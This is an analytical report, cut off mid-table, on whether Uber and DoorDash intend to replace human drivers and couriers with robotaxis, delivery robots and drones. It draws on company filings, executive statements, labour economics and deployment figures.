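# Do Uber, DoorDash and other app platforms aim to replace their drivers and couriers with machines?

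## How do the platforms use human labour, and what would it mean to aim to replace it?

Uber and DoorDash are American platforms, companies whose apps match customers with workers or vehicles and take part of what the customer pays. Uber launched in 2009 and now arranges rides and food deliveries in about 70 countries. In the third quarter of 2026 it arranged 4.1 billion trips and had $59.8 billion in gross bookings, roughly everything its customers paid apart from tips, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). DoorDash delivers meals and groceries, mostly in the United States. The drivers and couriers are gig workers, who earn money job by job through the app, usually as independent contractors rather than employees.

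Both companies also spend money on machines that could do the same work. An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself, at least within a defined area and set of conditions. A robotaxi is an autonomous car that carries paying passengers, and a delivery robot is a small self-driving vehicle that carries goods on pavements or roads. Critics have argued for about a decade that the platforms want these machines to replace their workers, while Uber says it wants both workers and machines on one app. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "want" means.

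### One ride and one meal

When a passenger enters a destination, the Uber app shows a price and offers the trip to a nearby driver. The driver accepts, drives to the pickup point (usually for no extra pay), carries the passenger and closes the trip on a phone. Uber charges the passenger's card, keeps its share and passes the rest to the driver. Angelo (2026), in *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years*, describes the drivers as contractors who use their own cars and set their own hours. They also pay for fuel and repairs. Economists and investors call such a business asset-light because the workers or partners, not the platform, own the vehicles.

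The platform fee rate, or take rate, is the share of each payment the platform keeps. Uber's rate in late 2025 was 29.9% for rides and 19.2% for food delivery, according to Google's summary of the company, which copies Wikipedia and so deserves some caution. On the $20 ride, that would leave about $6 for Uber and $14 for the driver, though the split on a single trip can differ widely from the average. Little of the $6 is profit, since Uber has to cover insurance, customer support and marketing. Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) put the operating margin on rides at 7.6%, or about $1.50 on this ride.

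The published fee rate can also fall without drivers getting more, because analysts calculate it by dividing revenue by gross bookings, and revenue depends on accounting. A change to Uber's British business reduced the company's revenue by $1.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because payments to drivers moved from one line of the accounts to another. Uber told investors that the underlying economics had not changed.

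The money from a meal order is split more ways. On a $30 order, the restaurant takes the largest part, the courier gets a delivery payment plus any tip, and the platform collects fees from the customer and commission from the restaurant. The platform also sells advertising to restaurants, and by the end of 2025 this brought in more than 2% of the value of Uber's delivery orders, according to Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026). At a fee rate of 19.2%, the platform's share of the $30 is about $5.75.

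Most gig workers earn nothing between jobs because platforms pay for completed jobs, though a few cities have pay rules that count waiting time. Utilisation is the share of a driver's or vehicle's available time spent on paid trips. When it falls on a human network, the workers bear the loss. In its policy paper on autonomous vehicles, *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), Uber says that drivers weigh their time against what they might earn, and that many log off when demand drops. A robotaxi can't switch to private use when demand drops, and its owner has paid for it whether it moves or not. Replacing drivers with machines therefore removes the driver's pay, but leaves the platform or its partners with the cost of empty hours that drivers used to absorb.

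Platforms sometimes help workers when their costs rise. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash set aside $50 million in 2026 to support couriers struggling because of the Iran war. DoorDash's finance chief, Ravi Inukonda, told investors that the company "did have to push out some investments" to make room for this. DoorDash had planned to spend heavily that year on projects including robot deliveries, but it is unclear from Inukonda's remark which investments were delayed.

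Drivers and couriers are usually independent contractors, but there are exceptions. DoorDash's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) describes its couriers, called "Dashers", as generally independent contractors, but as employees of DoorDash or another firm in some places. According to *Note 14* to Uber's 2025 accounts, several Swiss authorities have classified Uber's drivers or couriers as employees, and Uber is contesting those decisions.

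### Who does the work, and for how many hours

Uber says a record 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned over $25 billion through its platform in the second quarter of 2026. That averages about $190 a week per person, before fuel and other costs. Angelo put the number of drivers and couriers at 9.5 million in February 2026, and it was 7.4 million in a 2024 earnings call (MarketBeat, 2024). The workforce therefore grew by more than a third while Uber was signing up robotaxi partners.

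That average is low mainly because most people work only a little. Worldwide, 61% of drivers and couriers use Uber for fewer than 20 hours a week and 85% for fewer than 40, according to Uber. DoorDash's couriers do even less. Public First's *U.S. Economic Impact Report 2025*, which DoorDash commissioned, counts over 8 million Dashers in the United States in 2025. They earned nearly $20 billion including tips, or less than $2,500 each on average, and spent about four hours a week delivering in the last quarter. A year earlier, DoorDash had reported more than 7 million Dashers and over $16 billion in earnings. The two companies' headcounts don't compare well, because DoorDash includes anyone who delivered during the year, while Uber usually counts by the month. DoorDash's hours also seem to cover only time on a delivery, since an earlier Public First report, *Delivering the Goods*, used that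 measure. It found that around 90% of Dashers delivered for less than ten hours a week in late 2023.

A platform could lose most of its workers and still keep most of its labour, or the reverse, because the minority who work long weeks supply a disproportionate share of the hours. Suppose, for illustration, that Uber's under-20-hours group averages 8 hours a week, the middle group 30 and the 40-and-over group 50. The last group, 15% of the people, would supply about 38% of the hours, while the under-20-hours group, 61% of the people, would supply about a quarter.

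In Public First's survey of 1,210 recent Dashers, 85% had other income or responsibilities, such as another job, studies or children at home, and 63% were women. If they could not earn through a delivery or ride app, 34% said they would not replace the income. DoorDash tends to present this as proof of the work's flexibility. It could equally mean that these people have few other options, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

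### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most researchers now approach questions of this kind with a model developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who explain it for a general audience in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In this model, production is a set of tasks, each of which a firm can give to a person or a machine. Besides driving, a driver lifts luggage, helps frail passengers to the door, cleans the car and keeps it roadworthy. A courier parks, finds the right bag on a restaurant counter and climbs the stairs. Machines take over tasks one at a time, and a job disappears only when too little work is left to justify paying a person.

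Three forces then decide how much human work remains. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when cheaper or better service enlarges the market. And automation can create new tasks for people, such as watching over robotaxis from a control room. For ride-hailing, a stripped-down version fits on one line:

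H = (1 − m) × T × h + N

Here H is total hours of human work, T the number of trips, m the share of trips that machines make, h the hours a person needs for one trip, and N the hours of new work. If people make 100 trips at half an hour each, they work 50 hours. If machines then take 30% of trips and lower prices raise the total to 120, people make 84 trips in 42 hours, so new tasks would have to supply 8 hours to keep human work at 50.

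Without new tasks, the market has to grow by m/(1 − m) for human hours to hold steady, where m is the share of trips made by machines. The required growth is 11% when machines make a tenth of trips, 43% at three tenths, 100% at half and 900% at nine tenths. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how large they think the machines' share will become. Growth can plausibly cover the early losses, but it is hard to see people taking ten times as many rides, as the nine-tenths case would require.

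Uber estimates that autonomous vehicles made 0.1% of ride-hailing trips worldwide at the start of 2026. Its record number of drivers is therefore weak evidence about its intentions, because it would have needed more drivers that year whether it planned to keep them or replace them.

Some of the work in N is not entirely new. Robotaxis need cleaning, charging and repair, which drivers already do for their own cars without separate pay. Uber lists fleet management, maintenance and remote operations among the possible new roles, but expects that they are "unlikely to absorb the majority of affected drivers".

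The model was built for firms in general, but a gig platform could replace workers without laying them off, as an automating factory has to, because it never promised anyone a shift. Its workers would get fewer offers and wait longer between them until some gave up. Journalists and regulators would have no dismissals to count, even if the platform had replaced much of its workforce.

### The charge and the denial

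One criticism of the platforms is that they use gig work as a stopgap until the machines are ready. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, author of *Throwing Rocks at the Google Bus* (2016), argued that Uber's drivers are the research and development for its driverless future, and that they are using their own labour and cars to bring about their later unemployment. On this view, the contractor model and automation are parts of the same plan. Drivers build up the customer base at their own expense, and the company can let them go at no cost once it has something cheaper.

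In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri argue that firms use on-demand workers to fill the gap between what software can do and what customers expect. As the software improves, the gap moves and the firms need people for different tasks. Each job is therefore temporary, but Gray and Suri do not expect the need for people to end.

Uber denies that it plans to run a service without people. In its policy paper, Uber wrote that the future of mobility "should not be a choice between humans and robots" and argued for a hybrid network, in which human drivers and AVs serve customers through one app. The company had already named "building a hybrid future" as one of six strategic priorities on a 2025 earnings call, where it also spoke of broadening the ways its drivers and couriers could earn. But Uber accepts in the policy paper that AVs could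 mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", and it leaves open how many people the service would need.

The contractor model also weakens Rushkoff's reading in one respect. Platforms pay nothing to keep contractors on standby, just as they pay nothing to dismiss them, and the contractors bring their own cars. Whether these advantages outweigh the saving from removing the driver depends on costs and on how uneven demand is, so it can't be inferred from the workers' contractor status alone.

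### Four things "aim to replace" can mean

In the simplest sense, a company aims to replace its workers if its leaders say so. The evidence includes speeches, filings and internal documents released in court, which are the best source. What a company says publicly may depend on its audience. Uber's policy paper is written for cities and regulators who worry about lost work, while its quarterly remarks are for shareholders who worry that Uber will miss the robotaxi market. Claims that Uber makes consistently to both groups are stronger evidence than claims it makes to only one. In *Building a simpler, faster Uber*, a message to staff, chief executive Khosrowshahi (2026) promised to "invest even more in drivers, couriers and merchants" and to "build the autonomous future". These promises are consistent with nearly every theory of what Uber wants.

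Spending can also be evidence of a platform's goal. Uber says it expects to commit over $10 billion to autonomous vehicles over the coming years, and DoorDash's *Q4 2025 Earnings Press Release* names an autonomous delivery platform among the areas that should set the company apart. But a platform that would happily keep its drivers might spend the same money for fear of losing customers to a rival's robotaxis. Spending on human workers would help distinguish the two motives, because a company trying to replace them should lose interest in recruiting. In mid-2026 Uber was short of motorcycle drivers in Brazil, and its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said it was moving money from attracting customers to attracting drivers. This counts slightly against the theory that human workers are a stopgap, but only in Brazil and only for now. Dispatch rules would be better evidence, such as whether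 the app sends a robot when a human driver is just as close, and what minimum number of trips the platform has promised its robotaxi partners.

A company can also foresee a result without seeking it. Philosophers have long distinguished such side effects from what people intend, and the legal philosopher Antony Duff offered a useful test: would the agent count the action as a failure if the result did not come about? Suppose robotaxis enlarged the market so much that every driver stayed busy. If Uber's executives would be pleased, they foresee displacement without aiming at it. If the business case fails unless the company stops paying drivers, displacement is part of the plan, even if the executives regret it. A driver who gets fewer trips loses income whether or not the company intended it. The evidence of intent is more in financial projections than in statements of concern.

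Last, a company may have an incentive to replace its drivers that it has not yet acted on. If a machine can complete a trip for less than a person, at the same quality and with idle hours counted, a profit-seeking platform has a reason to switch whatever its current managers believe. Even a sincere promise to keep drivers could end once machines become cheaper. The relevant evidence is therefore cost per trip, competition and regulation.

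Each of these can apply to full or partial automation, and people on opposite sides often have different ones in mind. Full automation would leave no human drivers or couriers in the service. Partial automation can divide the work by place, time of day or task. For example, robots could take short trips in good weather while people do the rest. Khosrowshahi forecasts, as Angelo reports, that robots could make most of Uber's trips in 15 to 20 years, which would be a very large change but still partial automation.

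Uber could replace its drivers in large cities and still rely on people elsewhere. It told investors that its 20 largest American cities bring in 30% of its US gross bookings and a quarter of its US profits, and that it expects to serve a growing number of towns and suburbs mainly with human drivers over the next five to ten years. Uber had a reason to stress those figures, since it was trying to calm shareholders who feared that robotaxi firms could take its best markets. If robots took every trip in all 20 cities and nothing else changed, people would still handle about 70% of Uber's US gross bookings, but a full-time driver in San Francisco would be out of work.

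## What has Uber said and done about replacing its drivers?

Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber and ran it until 2017, spoke about replacing drivers in May 2014 at the Code Conference, a technology industry event in California. He said Uber could be expensive because "you're paying for the other dude in the car", and that without that person, taking an Uber anywhere would become cheaper than owning a car. When his interviewer asked what he would tell drivers, he replied that this was the way of the world.

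Uber had no self-driving programme at the time, so Kalanick was describing an incentive more than a plan, and he was fairly open about it. About $14 of the $20 ride described earlier goes to the driver, and the cheap rides he looked forward to depended on not paying that $14. By Duff's test for separating aims from side effects, removing the driver was therefore part of the aim.

### Uber's own self-driving unit

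Within a year Uber had begun working on it, opening a research centre in Pittsburgh in 2015 and staffing it largely with roboticists from Carnegie Mellon University. The centre grew into the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). S&P Global Mobility, a research firm that forecasts car markets, describes ATG's goal as a proprietary system "to replace human drivers, reduce costs and lead the market". That is the analysts' wording, but it is consistent with what Kalanick said.

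In August 2016 Uber agreed to buy Otto, a start-up that former Google engineers had founded to build self-driving trucks, for shares worth about $680 million. That month Kalanick told Business Insider that if a rival developed self-driving cars first and ran a cheaper network, "Uber is no longer a thing". A rival's robotaxis would be a threat only because they had no driver to pay, so either fear of competitors or a wish to cut labour costs would have led Uber to make the same purchases.

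The Otto deal also led to a lawsuit. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, accused Uber in 2017 of using trade secrets that Otto's co-founder had taken with him, and the two companies settled a year later. The case made some of Uber's internal planning public. According to TechCrunch's 2019 report on the court documents, Uber's planners assumed in 2016 that it would have 13,000 self-driving cars by 2019, and a few months later raised the figure to more than 75,000. These projections are better evidence of intent than Kalanick's public statements, because Uber did not write them for the public. They suggest that Uber planned to replace drivers on a large scale, but not that it planned a service without any drivers.

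The technology was nowhere near ready for this. Morris (2017), in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, described internal figures obtained by the news site Recode. In the week ending 8 March 2017, drivers in Uber's test cars had to take over once every 0.8 miles, slightly more often than in January. Most takeovers were for small faults such as misread lane markings, but drivers had to prevent a serious accident once every 200 miles. Waymo had reported one takeover every 5,000 miles in California in 2016. The comparison is rough, because the companies counted different things and Uber did much of its driving in Pittsburgh, where the streets are harder to drive than a Californian highway. Even so, Uber's serious takeovers alone were 25 times as frequent as all of Waymo's reported takeovers.

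Morris also notes that Uber had called self-driving an "existential" necessity and had publicly mischaracterised why its test cars missed stop lights in San Francisco. The mischaracterisation is a reason to read the company's other public statements from this period with some care.

In November 2017 Uber agreed to buy up to 24,000 Volvo XC90s between 2019 and 2021 and fit them with its own self-driving system. Uber would have owned the cars, which would have broken with its asset-light model. The fleet would have been small next to the 3.9 million drivers Uber counted at the end of 2018. Uber never put anywhere near 24,000 self-driving cars on the road.

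On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months and closed its Arizona operation.

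### What Uber told investors in 2019

In April 2019, while still running ATG, Uber filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. In the risk section, it warned that its investment in autonomous vehicles might add to drivers' dissatisfaction, "as it may reduce the need for Drivers". Lawyers write such sections partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so they list nearly everything that could go wrong. The warning shows that Uber foresaw displacement and thought it likely enough to disclose, but not that displacement was its goal.

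Elsewhere in the prospectus Uber predicted "a long period of hybrid autonomy". AVs would take simple trips, such as those on well-mapped routes in good weather, while drivers would serve most of the demand and handle heavy traffic, complicated routes and unusual weather. The idea of a hybrid network therefore predates Uber's current campaign with regulators. Uber described it to investors in 2019, when it owned a self-driving unit and stood to gain more than it does today from a quick end to human driving.

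Uber spent $457 million on research and development for ATG and related projects in 2018. In 2019 SoftBank, Toyota and the parts maker Denso invested $1 billion in ATG at a valuation of more than $7 billion. In December 2020 Uber handed ATG to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and invested $400 million in Aurora, receiving shares in return, though most reports call the deal a sale. S&P Global Mobility puts Uber's stake after the deal at 26%. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth*, writes that Uber had recognised it lacked the money to develop its own robotaxis.

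Uber therefore stopped building self-driving cars but kept a financial interest in them, since a quarter of Aurora would be worth a great deal if the technology worked. The deal suggests that Uber wanted robotaxis but couldn't afford to wait for its own, and it is hard to reconcile with a determination to replace drivers whatever the expense.

### Return through partners

After 2020 Uber set out to become the app where passengers book other companies' robotaxis. Uber says in its policy paper that it has partnerships with more than 25 autonomous-vehicle developers, and Singh, in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, put the number above 30 in November 2026. These counts include makers of delivery robots and self-driving lorries. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), a weaker source because it is a machine-generated news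 summary, mentions agreements with "more than a dozen" robotaxi makers.

In the United States, Uber passengers can get a Waymo in Austin or Atlanta, an Avride car in Dallas and a Motional car in Las Vegas. In the Gulf, the Chinese company WeRide supplies robotaxis in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh. Some partners began with a human operator on board, which saves no labour. Motional was one of them, but it began serving Uber customers with fully driverless cars at the start of December 2026 (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*).

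Uber's largest commitment is its plan to put more than $10 billion into AVs over several years. Finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy said on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that part of the money buys shares in companies that write self-driving software. The payments are linked to milestones, and the deals give Uber priority access when the companies' systems are ready. He said these partners have raised another $2.50 elsewhere for every dollar Uber has invested. The rest of the money, he said, supports depots, fleet operations and carmakers that want firm orders before they build. Uber has talked about commitments for some 120,000 vehicles.

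Two of the orders are with American electric-car makers. Uber invested $300 million in Lucid and plans to take at least 20,000 of its Gravity SUVs, fitted with software from the start-up Nuro. A deal with Rivian starts at $300 million and 10,000 cars. According to S&P Global Mobility, Uber could invest up to $1.25 billion by 2031 if Rivian meets autonomy targets, and Smart Cities Dive puts the eventual order at up to 50,000 cars. Chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi expects the Lucid to cost $70,000 to $80,000. At that price, 120,000 vehicles would cost $8.4 billion to $9.6 billion, nearly the whole budget, before any spending on software or depots. Rivian's cars should be cheaper, and Krishnamurthy said Uber is looking for outside financiers to cover some of the cost.

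How many robotaxis Uber ends up owning could matter more to drivers than the headline sum. A partner that owns a robotaxi bears most of the loss when it sits idle, but if Uber owns it, Uber has a reason to offer it the next trip ahead of a human driver, who costs the company nothing while waiting. Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, an analyst's note for the investment research firm Morningstar, argues that Uber would do best to leave ownership to partners but may have to finance vehicles itself now that Waymo is increasingly entering new cities alone.

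The $10 billion is about what drivers and couriers earn through Uber in five weeks, since they earn over $25 billion a quarter. Uber also spent about $4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on shares in Delivery Hero, a Berlin-based food-delivery company that it has agreed to buy and whose business still depends on human couriers. Uber would be unlikely to make that purchase if it expected people to disappear from its network within a few years. The purchase is much weaker evidence of what Uber expects for drivers in San Francisco, or for the 2040s.

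### Data for everyone's robots

AV Labs, a unit Uber set up in 2026, looks like the least defensive part of its programme. Self-driving companies are moving from software with many explicit rules to "end-to-end" models, which learn to drive from very large amounts of recorded driving. Each company needs examples of rare and awkward situations, which are slow to collect. Uber is equipping hundreds of cars with robotaxi-grade sensors, sending them out in situations typical of ride-hailing and offering the recordings to all its partners. S&P Global Mobility reports that AV Labs turns data from Uber's operations into training material, and that Uber plans to collect over 3 million hours of driving data using software from the chipmaker Nvidia.

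Rushkoff's charge that drivers are the research and development for a driverless Uber is closest to literally true here, although the sensor recordings Khosrowshahi described come from specially equipped cars, not ordinary drivers' phones. Uber is trying to make the technology arrive sooner. Khosrowshahi told investors, "We want to be a part of that acceleration." If Uber had only wanted to protect itself against Waymo, it could have signed supply contracts and waited.

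Uber may instead be sharing its data so widely to weaken Waymo's bargaining power, rather than to replace drivers. Khosrowshahi also said Uber did not want to depend on one partner and wanted a competitive field with "attractive commercials", meaning good terms for Uber. Ten mediocre suppliers would leave it in a stronger position than one excellent supplier. I find this more convincing than the idea that Uber is generous with its data, but the effect on drivers would be much the same, since either way more companies learn to automate their work.

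### Targets and the number of cars on the road

Khosrowshahi said on a call in August 2026 that Uber expects to run vehicles that use Nvidia's software in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027 and in 28 cities worldwide by 2028. Smart Cities Dive reported the 28 cities as the plan for Uber's robotaxis in general, but the figure covers only the Nvidia vehicles, and Uber may add other cities with other partners. Uber also intends to carry the largest share of the world's autonomous ride-hailing trips by 2029.

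Uber's target for 2026 was more modest. *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Khosrowshahi as saying in August that AVs were live on Uber in seven cities, "on track for as many as 15 by year-end". At least one launch has been delayed. In June, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) reported that the Lucid and Nuro service would start in the San Francisco Bay Area later in the year and reach Houston by mid-2027. The cars did not begin tests without a safety operator until November, in four Silicon Valley cities, and AiSeek gives the new public launch date as the first quarter of 2027.

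The gap is wider for vehicles. S&P Global Mobility reports a goal of 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, but when Uber and Nvidia announced that number in October 2025, they said growth would begin in 2027. ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Khosrowshahi forecast about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on the platform by the end of that year and more than 2,000 by 2027.

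Khosrowshahi said in August that AVs were making hundreds of thousands of Uber's roughly 300 million weekly trips, "even less than 0.5%" of the total. By his figures, the share is well below 0.5%, which would be 1.5 million trips a week; 300,000 trips would be 0.1%. The total includes meal deliveries, so the share of rides alone would be higher.

The later vehicle counts allow a rough check. Khosrowshahi said robotaxis on Uber often make between the mid-20s and the low 30s of trips a day. At 30 a day, the fleets would produce the following, measured against today's 300 million weekly trips:

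| Fully autonomous vehicles | Trips a week | Share of Uber's current trips |
|---|---|---|
| 700 (expected by end of 2026) | 147,000 | 0.05% |
| 2,000 (expected by 2027) | 420,000 | 0.14% |
| 120,000 (all commitments Uber has discussed) | 25 million | 8% |
| 714,000 | 150 million | 50% |

The figure in the first row is below the "hundreds of thousands" that Khosrowshahi had already claimed in August. He may have been including delivery robots or cars with an operator on board, which the 700 would leave out. As the last row shows, making half of Uber's current trips would take a robotaxi fleet about six times as large as Uber's total stated commitments, and some of those trips are deliveries that a robotaxi cannot finish at the customer's door. Uber's orders are therefore consistent with replacing drivers in several big cities, but are far too small to replace them across the network.

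Uber has been short of drivers in some countries, partly because of high fuel prices. Szumski suggests that if the shortage continues, Uber may have to make up for it by bringing in AVs faster than it would like, at some cost to profits.

### The 3,300 jobs Uber cut in September

In September 2026 Uber announced that it would cut 3,300 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. That workforce does not include drivers or couriers, and Uber did not remove any of them from the app as part of the cut. Osmonbekov reports that Khosrowshahi blamed an organisation that had grown too big to manage and spent too much time coordinating. Uber reduced the number of employees seven or more layers below him by 20%, halved the number of "micro-teams", whose managers had only one or two direct reports, and merged separate delivery teams.

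Khosrowshahi said Uber would reinvest the savings from the September cut in growth and in its priorities for the coming years, including self-driving cars. The cut is therefore evidence of where Uber wants to spend money, but not direct evidence of how many drivers it wants. AI coding tools may also have played some part. A month earlier, Krishnamurthy had told investors that these tools had doubled the amount of code each engineer produced, so Uber could hire more slowly. Khosrowshahi did not give that as the reason for the cut.

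### What the executives predict

Uber's executives have made several forecasts about human work since 2024, and at first sight they conflict.

Camiel Irving, who ran Uber's rides business in the United States and Canada, told a Fortune conference in October 2024 that fully replacing drivers was a long way off. Irving's main argument was that ride-hailing accounted for only 2% of Americans' journeys, so there was plenty of room for people and machines to grow together (Stoller, 2024, *Uber teases new gig opportunities for humans*).

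In October 2025 Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility and delivery, went further. He predicted at a business summit that the number of people working through Uber would rise as self-driving cars became more common, according to Semafor's *Uber predicts more human drivers with autonomous cars* (2025). He reasoned that Uber was still expanding into new markets, and that a self-driving fleet large enough for the busiest hour would stand idle for much of the day. But he also said self-driving cars would "take up some of that market growth". On this account, drivers would keep the trips they had, but self-driving cars would take some of the trips that would otherwise have gone to new drivers.

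In February 2026, Khosrowshahi predicted on *The Diary of a CEO*, a podcast for a general audience, that robots would do most trips in 15 to 20 years, but "probably not 10 years from now". He also said AI would be able to do the work of 70% to 80% of people within ten years, and that the loss of work would become more of a problem for society starting in about five years. When Angelo asked Uber for comment, a spokesperson pointed to earlier remarks in which Khosrowshahi expected the number of drivers and couriers to keep growing for several years.

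In the policy paper that followed, Uber concedes that many drivers could have less work. It writes that AVs "will also displace workers who rely on platform work", and that drivers in many cities will face "fewer, or different, trip opportunities over time". Uber estimates that one AV in California does the work of about four drivers, because most drivers work part-time while an AV is online for most of the day. At that ratio, 120,000 vehicles would do the work of 480,000 people, a little under 5% of Uber's 10.2 million drivers and couriers. The true number could be quite different, since the ratio comes from one state and the vehicles will go to many countries.

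This admission is only partly against Uber's own interest, because Uber gains from being candid about displacement as long as the blame falls mostly on its rivals. Harry Hartfield, Uber's director of AV policy, told Axios that Uber would not succeed in bringing AVs to Chicago, Boston or New York "if we are not engaging on what we know are the tough issues". Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* describes the paper as part of a campaign to get stalled AV laws moving. The admission also helps Uber argue that hybrid networks like its own are kinder to workers than driverless-only networks. Uber was lobbying for a rule favoring such networks by July 2026, as Popa (2026) reported in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*.

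The paper is also unclear about whether a hybrid network would be permanent or a step toward replacing drivers. Uber writes of "a phased transition to a hybrid model" and says drivers would "remain a core part of the network", which suggests the hybrid would be permanent. But Uber also says the model would give drivers "more time to adapt", which suggests their place may not be secure.

### Can all of this be true?

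The number of workers could still rise, as Maredia describes, if Khosrowshahi is right and robots make half of Uber's trips in 15 years. By the formula given earlier, human hours would hold steady if total trips doubled, which takes growth of just under 5% a year. Trips grew by 16% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer. But "most" could also mean 80%. Trips would then have to grow fivefold, or by about 11% a year for 15 years, to keep human hours steady. That would be hard for a company that already arranges 300 million trips a week, and Szumski expects growth in rides to slow in the long term.

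Geography also helps reconcile the forecasts. Uber says AVs probably won't be workable in 8,000 American cities on its network in the foreseeable future. On the August call, Krishnamurthy said fewer than 10% of eligible consumers in Uber's thinly populated US markets had used it in the past year, compared with more than half in dense ones. Uber could recruit heavily in thinly populated markets while drivers in Los Angeles lost trips, in which case the white paper's admission and Maredia's prediction would both come true for different people.

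A headcount can also rise while work per person falls. If ten drivers share 200 hours of work, each has 20 hours. If two more join and the total drops to 180, each has 15. The number of people on the app, which Uber's executives like to cite, is therefore a poor measure of whether Uber is replacing them.

However, Maredia gave no dates, the spokesperson spoke of several years, and Uber's policy paper refers to "the long run". Together, these statements describe a workforce that grows into the early 2030s and may shrink after that. If Uber believes this, none of its executives has said anything false, but a driver who heard only Maredia would be much more optimistic than one who read the policy paper.

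The predicted increase in human workers may not mean more drivers, either. Maredia's forecast also covered couriers. Khosrowshahi said on the podcast that Uber could offer its drivers delivery and shopping work, which he did not expect AI to take over soon. Since October 2025, some drivers have also been able to earn money on their phones by checking and labelling material for AI systems. Irving said in 2024 that even if autonomous vehicles were the only cars on the road, Uber would still be a platform for flexible work, but the work would be something other than driving.

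## What is DoorDash building, and which parts of a courier's job can its machines do?

Khosrowshahi suggested that Uber's drivers could move into delivery work because he did not expect AI to take it over soon. DoorDash is already trying to automate delivery. It has built a delivery robot and a drone and also uses other companies' machines, but human couriers still make nearly all its deliveries. Rijo (2026), in *DoorDash net income gains 91% to $466m in a record quarter*, reports 993 million DoorDash orders in the third quarter of 2026, or about 10.8 million a day.

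### Dot and the drone

The robot, Dot, is electric and about a tenth the size of a car. DoorDash (2025) introduced it on 30 September 2025 for neighbourhood trips on roads, cycle lanes, pavements and driveways. Dot weighs 350 pounds, carries up to 30 pounds of goods (or six large pizzas) and reaches 20 miles an hour. Its first customers were in Tempe and Mesa, near Phoenix, Arizona. A spokesperson told Restaurant Dive at the launch that Dot would reach 1.5 million people by the end of 2025, a figure that probably counts everyone living in the service area.

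The Salt Lake Tribune's *Robot in your bike lane?* (2026) quotes a DoorDash representative as saying, at a meeting in Salt Lake City in September 2026, that Dot's work in Arizona had by then saved 11,252 gallons of petrol that couriers' cars would have burned. At 25 miles a gallon, that is about 280,000 miles of driving. If each order saved two to four miles, Dot had made roughly 70,000 to 140,000 deliveries, about as many as DoorDash's whole network handles in ten to twenty minutes.

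By November 2026 DoorDash was testing its Dot robot in rain and snow in Salt Lake City, but not using it to deliver orders there. Couriers work all winter, so if Dot couldn't run in snow, DoorDash would still need them at the busiest times.

The drone is at an earlier stage. On 29 July 2026 DoorDash (2026) announced that it had received a Part 135 certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lets it operate as an air carrier. It was the eighth drone operator to get one. Quartz (2026) noted that DoorDash still needed a separate approval to fly beyond the operator's line of sight, which longer trips require.

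Two months later DoorDash showed the aircraft, which has six propellers and a winch for picking up and lowering orders. Browning (2026), in *DoorDash unveils end-to-end drone delivery system*, reports that DoorDash plans pilot programs in Northern California with Chipotle, Popeyes and a local restaurant. Deliveries in early tests averaged under five minutes from restaurant to customer, but the distances were short and the sample was limited.

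DoorDash also estimates, from a limited sample, that about 80% of typical American restaurant orders are small and light enough for the drone. But it wants the drone mainly for trips of three to five miles, which made up just over 20% of its orders in 2025. If 80% of those orders are also small and light enough, the drone would suit about 16% of all orders, or 1.7 million deliveries a day at DoorDash's current volume. Bad weather and blocks of flats would reduce that share.

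DoorDash was working with drone companies before it got its own certificate. It began in Australia in 2022 with Wing, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The American service started in Christiansburg, Virginia, with a single restaurant chain, Wendy's, according to DoorDash and Wing. Flytrex, an Israeli company, later joined in the Dallas area, where its drones could carry 6.6 pounds and reach more than 30,000 households, according to a company release on Business Wire. By July 2026, these partnerships had made tens of thousands of drone deliveries, out of more than 10 billion orders in DoorDash's history.

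Stanley Tang, the DoorDash co-founder who runs its robotics unit, DoorDash Labs, told Upstarts Media that the unit planned to rely on partners when it began in 2018 (*Robots! Drones! How DoorDash Is Building In Autonomous Delivery*). Most partners had a machine for only one kind of trip, so DoorDash began building its own. Tang also thought it wasteful to send a 4,000-pound car to deliver a sandwich. But in October 2025 DoorDash agreed to deliver some Phoenix orders in Waymo's cars, according to Fortune (2026).

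### The tasks in one delivery

DoorDash's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* says the founders made deliveries themselves in the early days and found that bringing someone a burrito on time and in good condition was much harder than it sounded. Most of the difficulty comes before and after the driving. The drone column in the table below combines what partners' drones already do with what DoorDash has designed its own drones to do.

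| Task | Dot | Drone | Who does what the machine can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the order | Yes, software assigns it | Yes, software assigns it | Nobody |
| Travel to the restaurant | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Wait for the food | Yes, parked outside | Depends on the loading system | Restaurant staff may hold the bag |
| Collect it from the counter | No | No | Restaurant staff, or a courier |
| Check it | No | No | Restaurant staff, with a scale |
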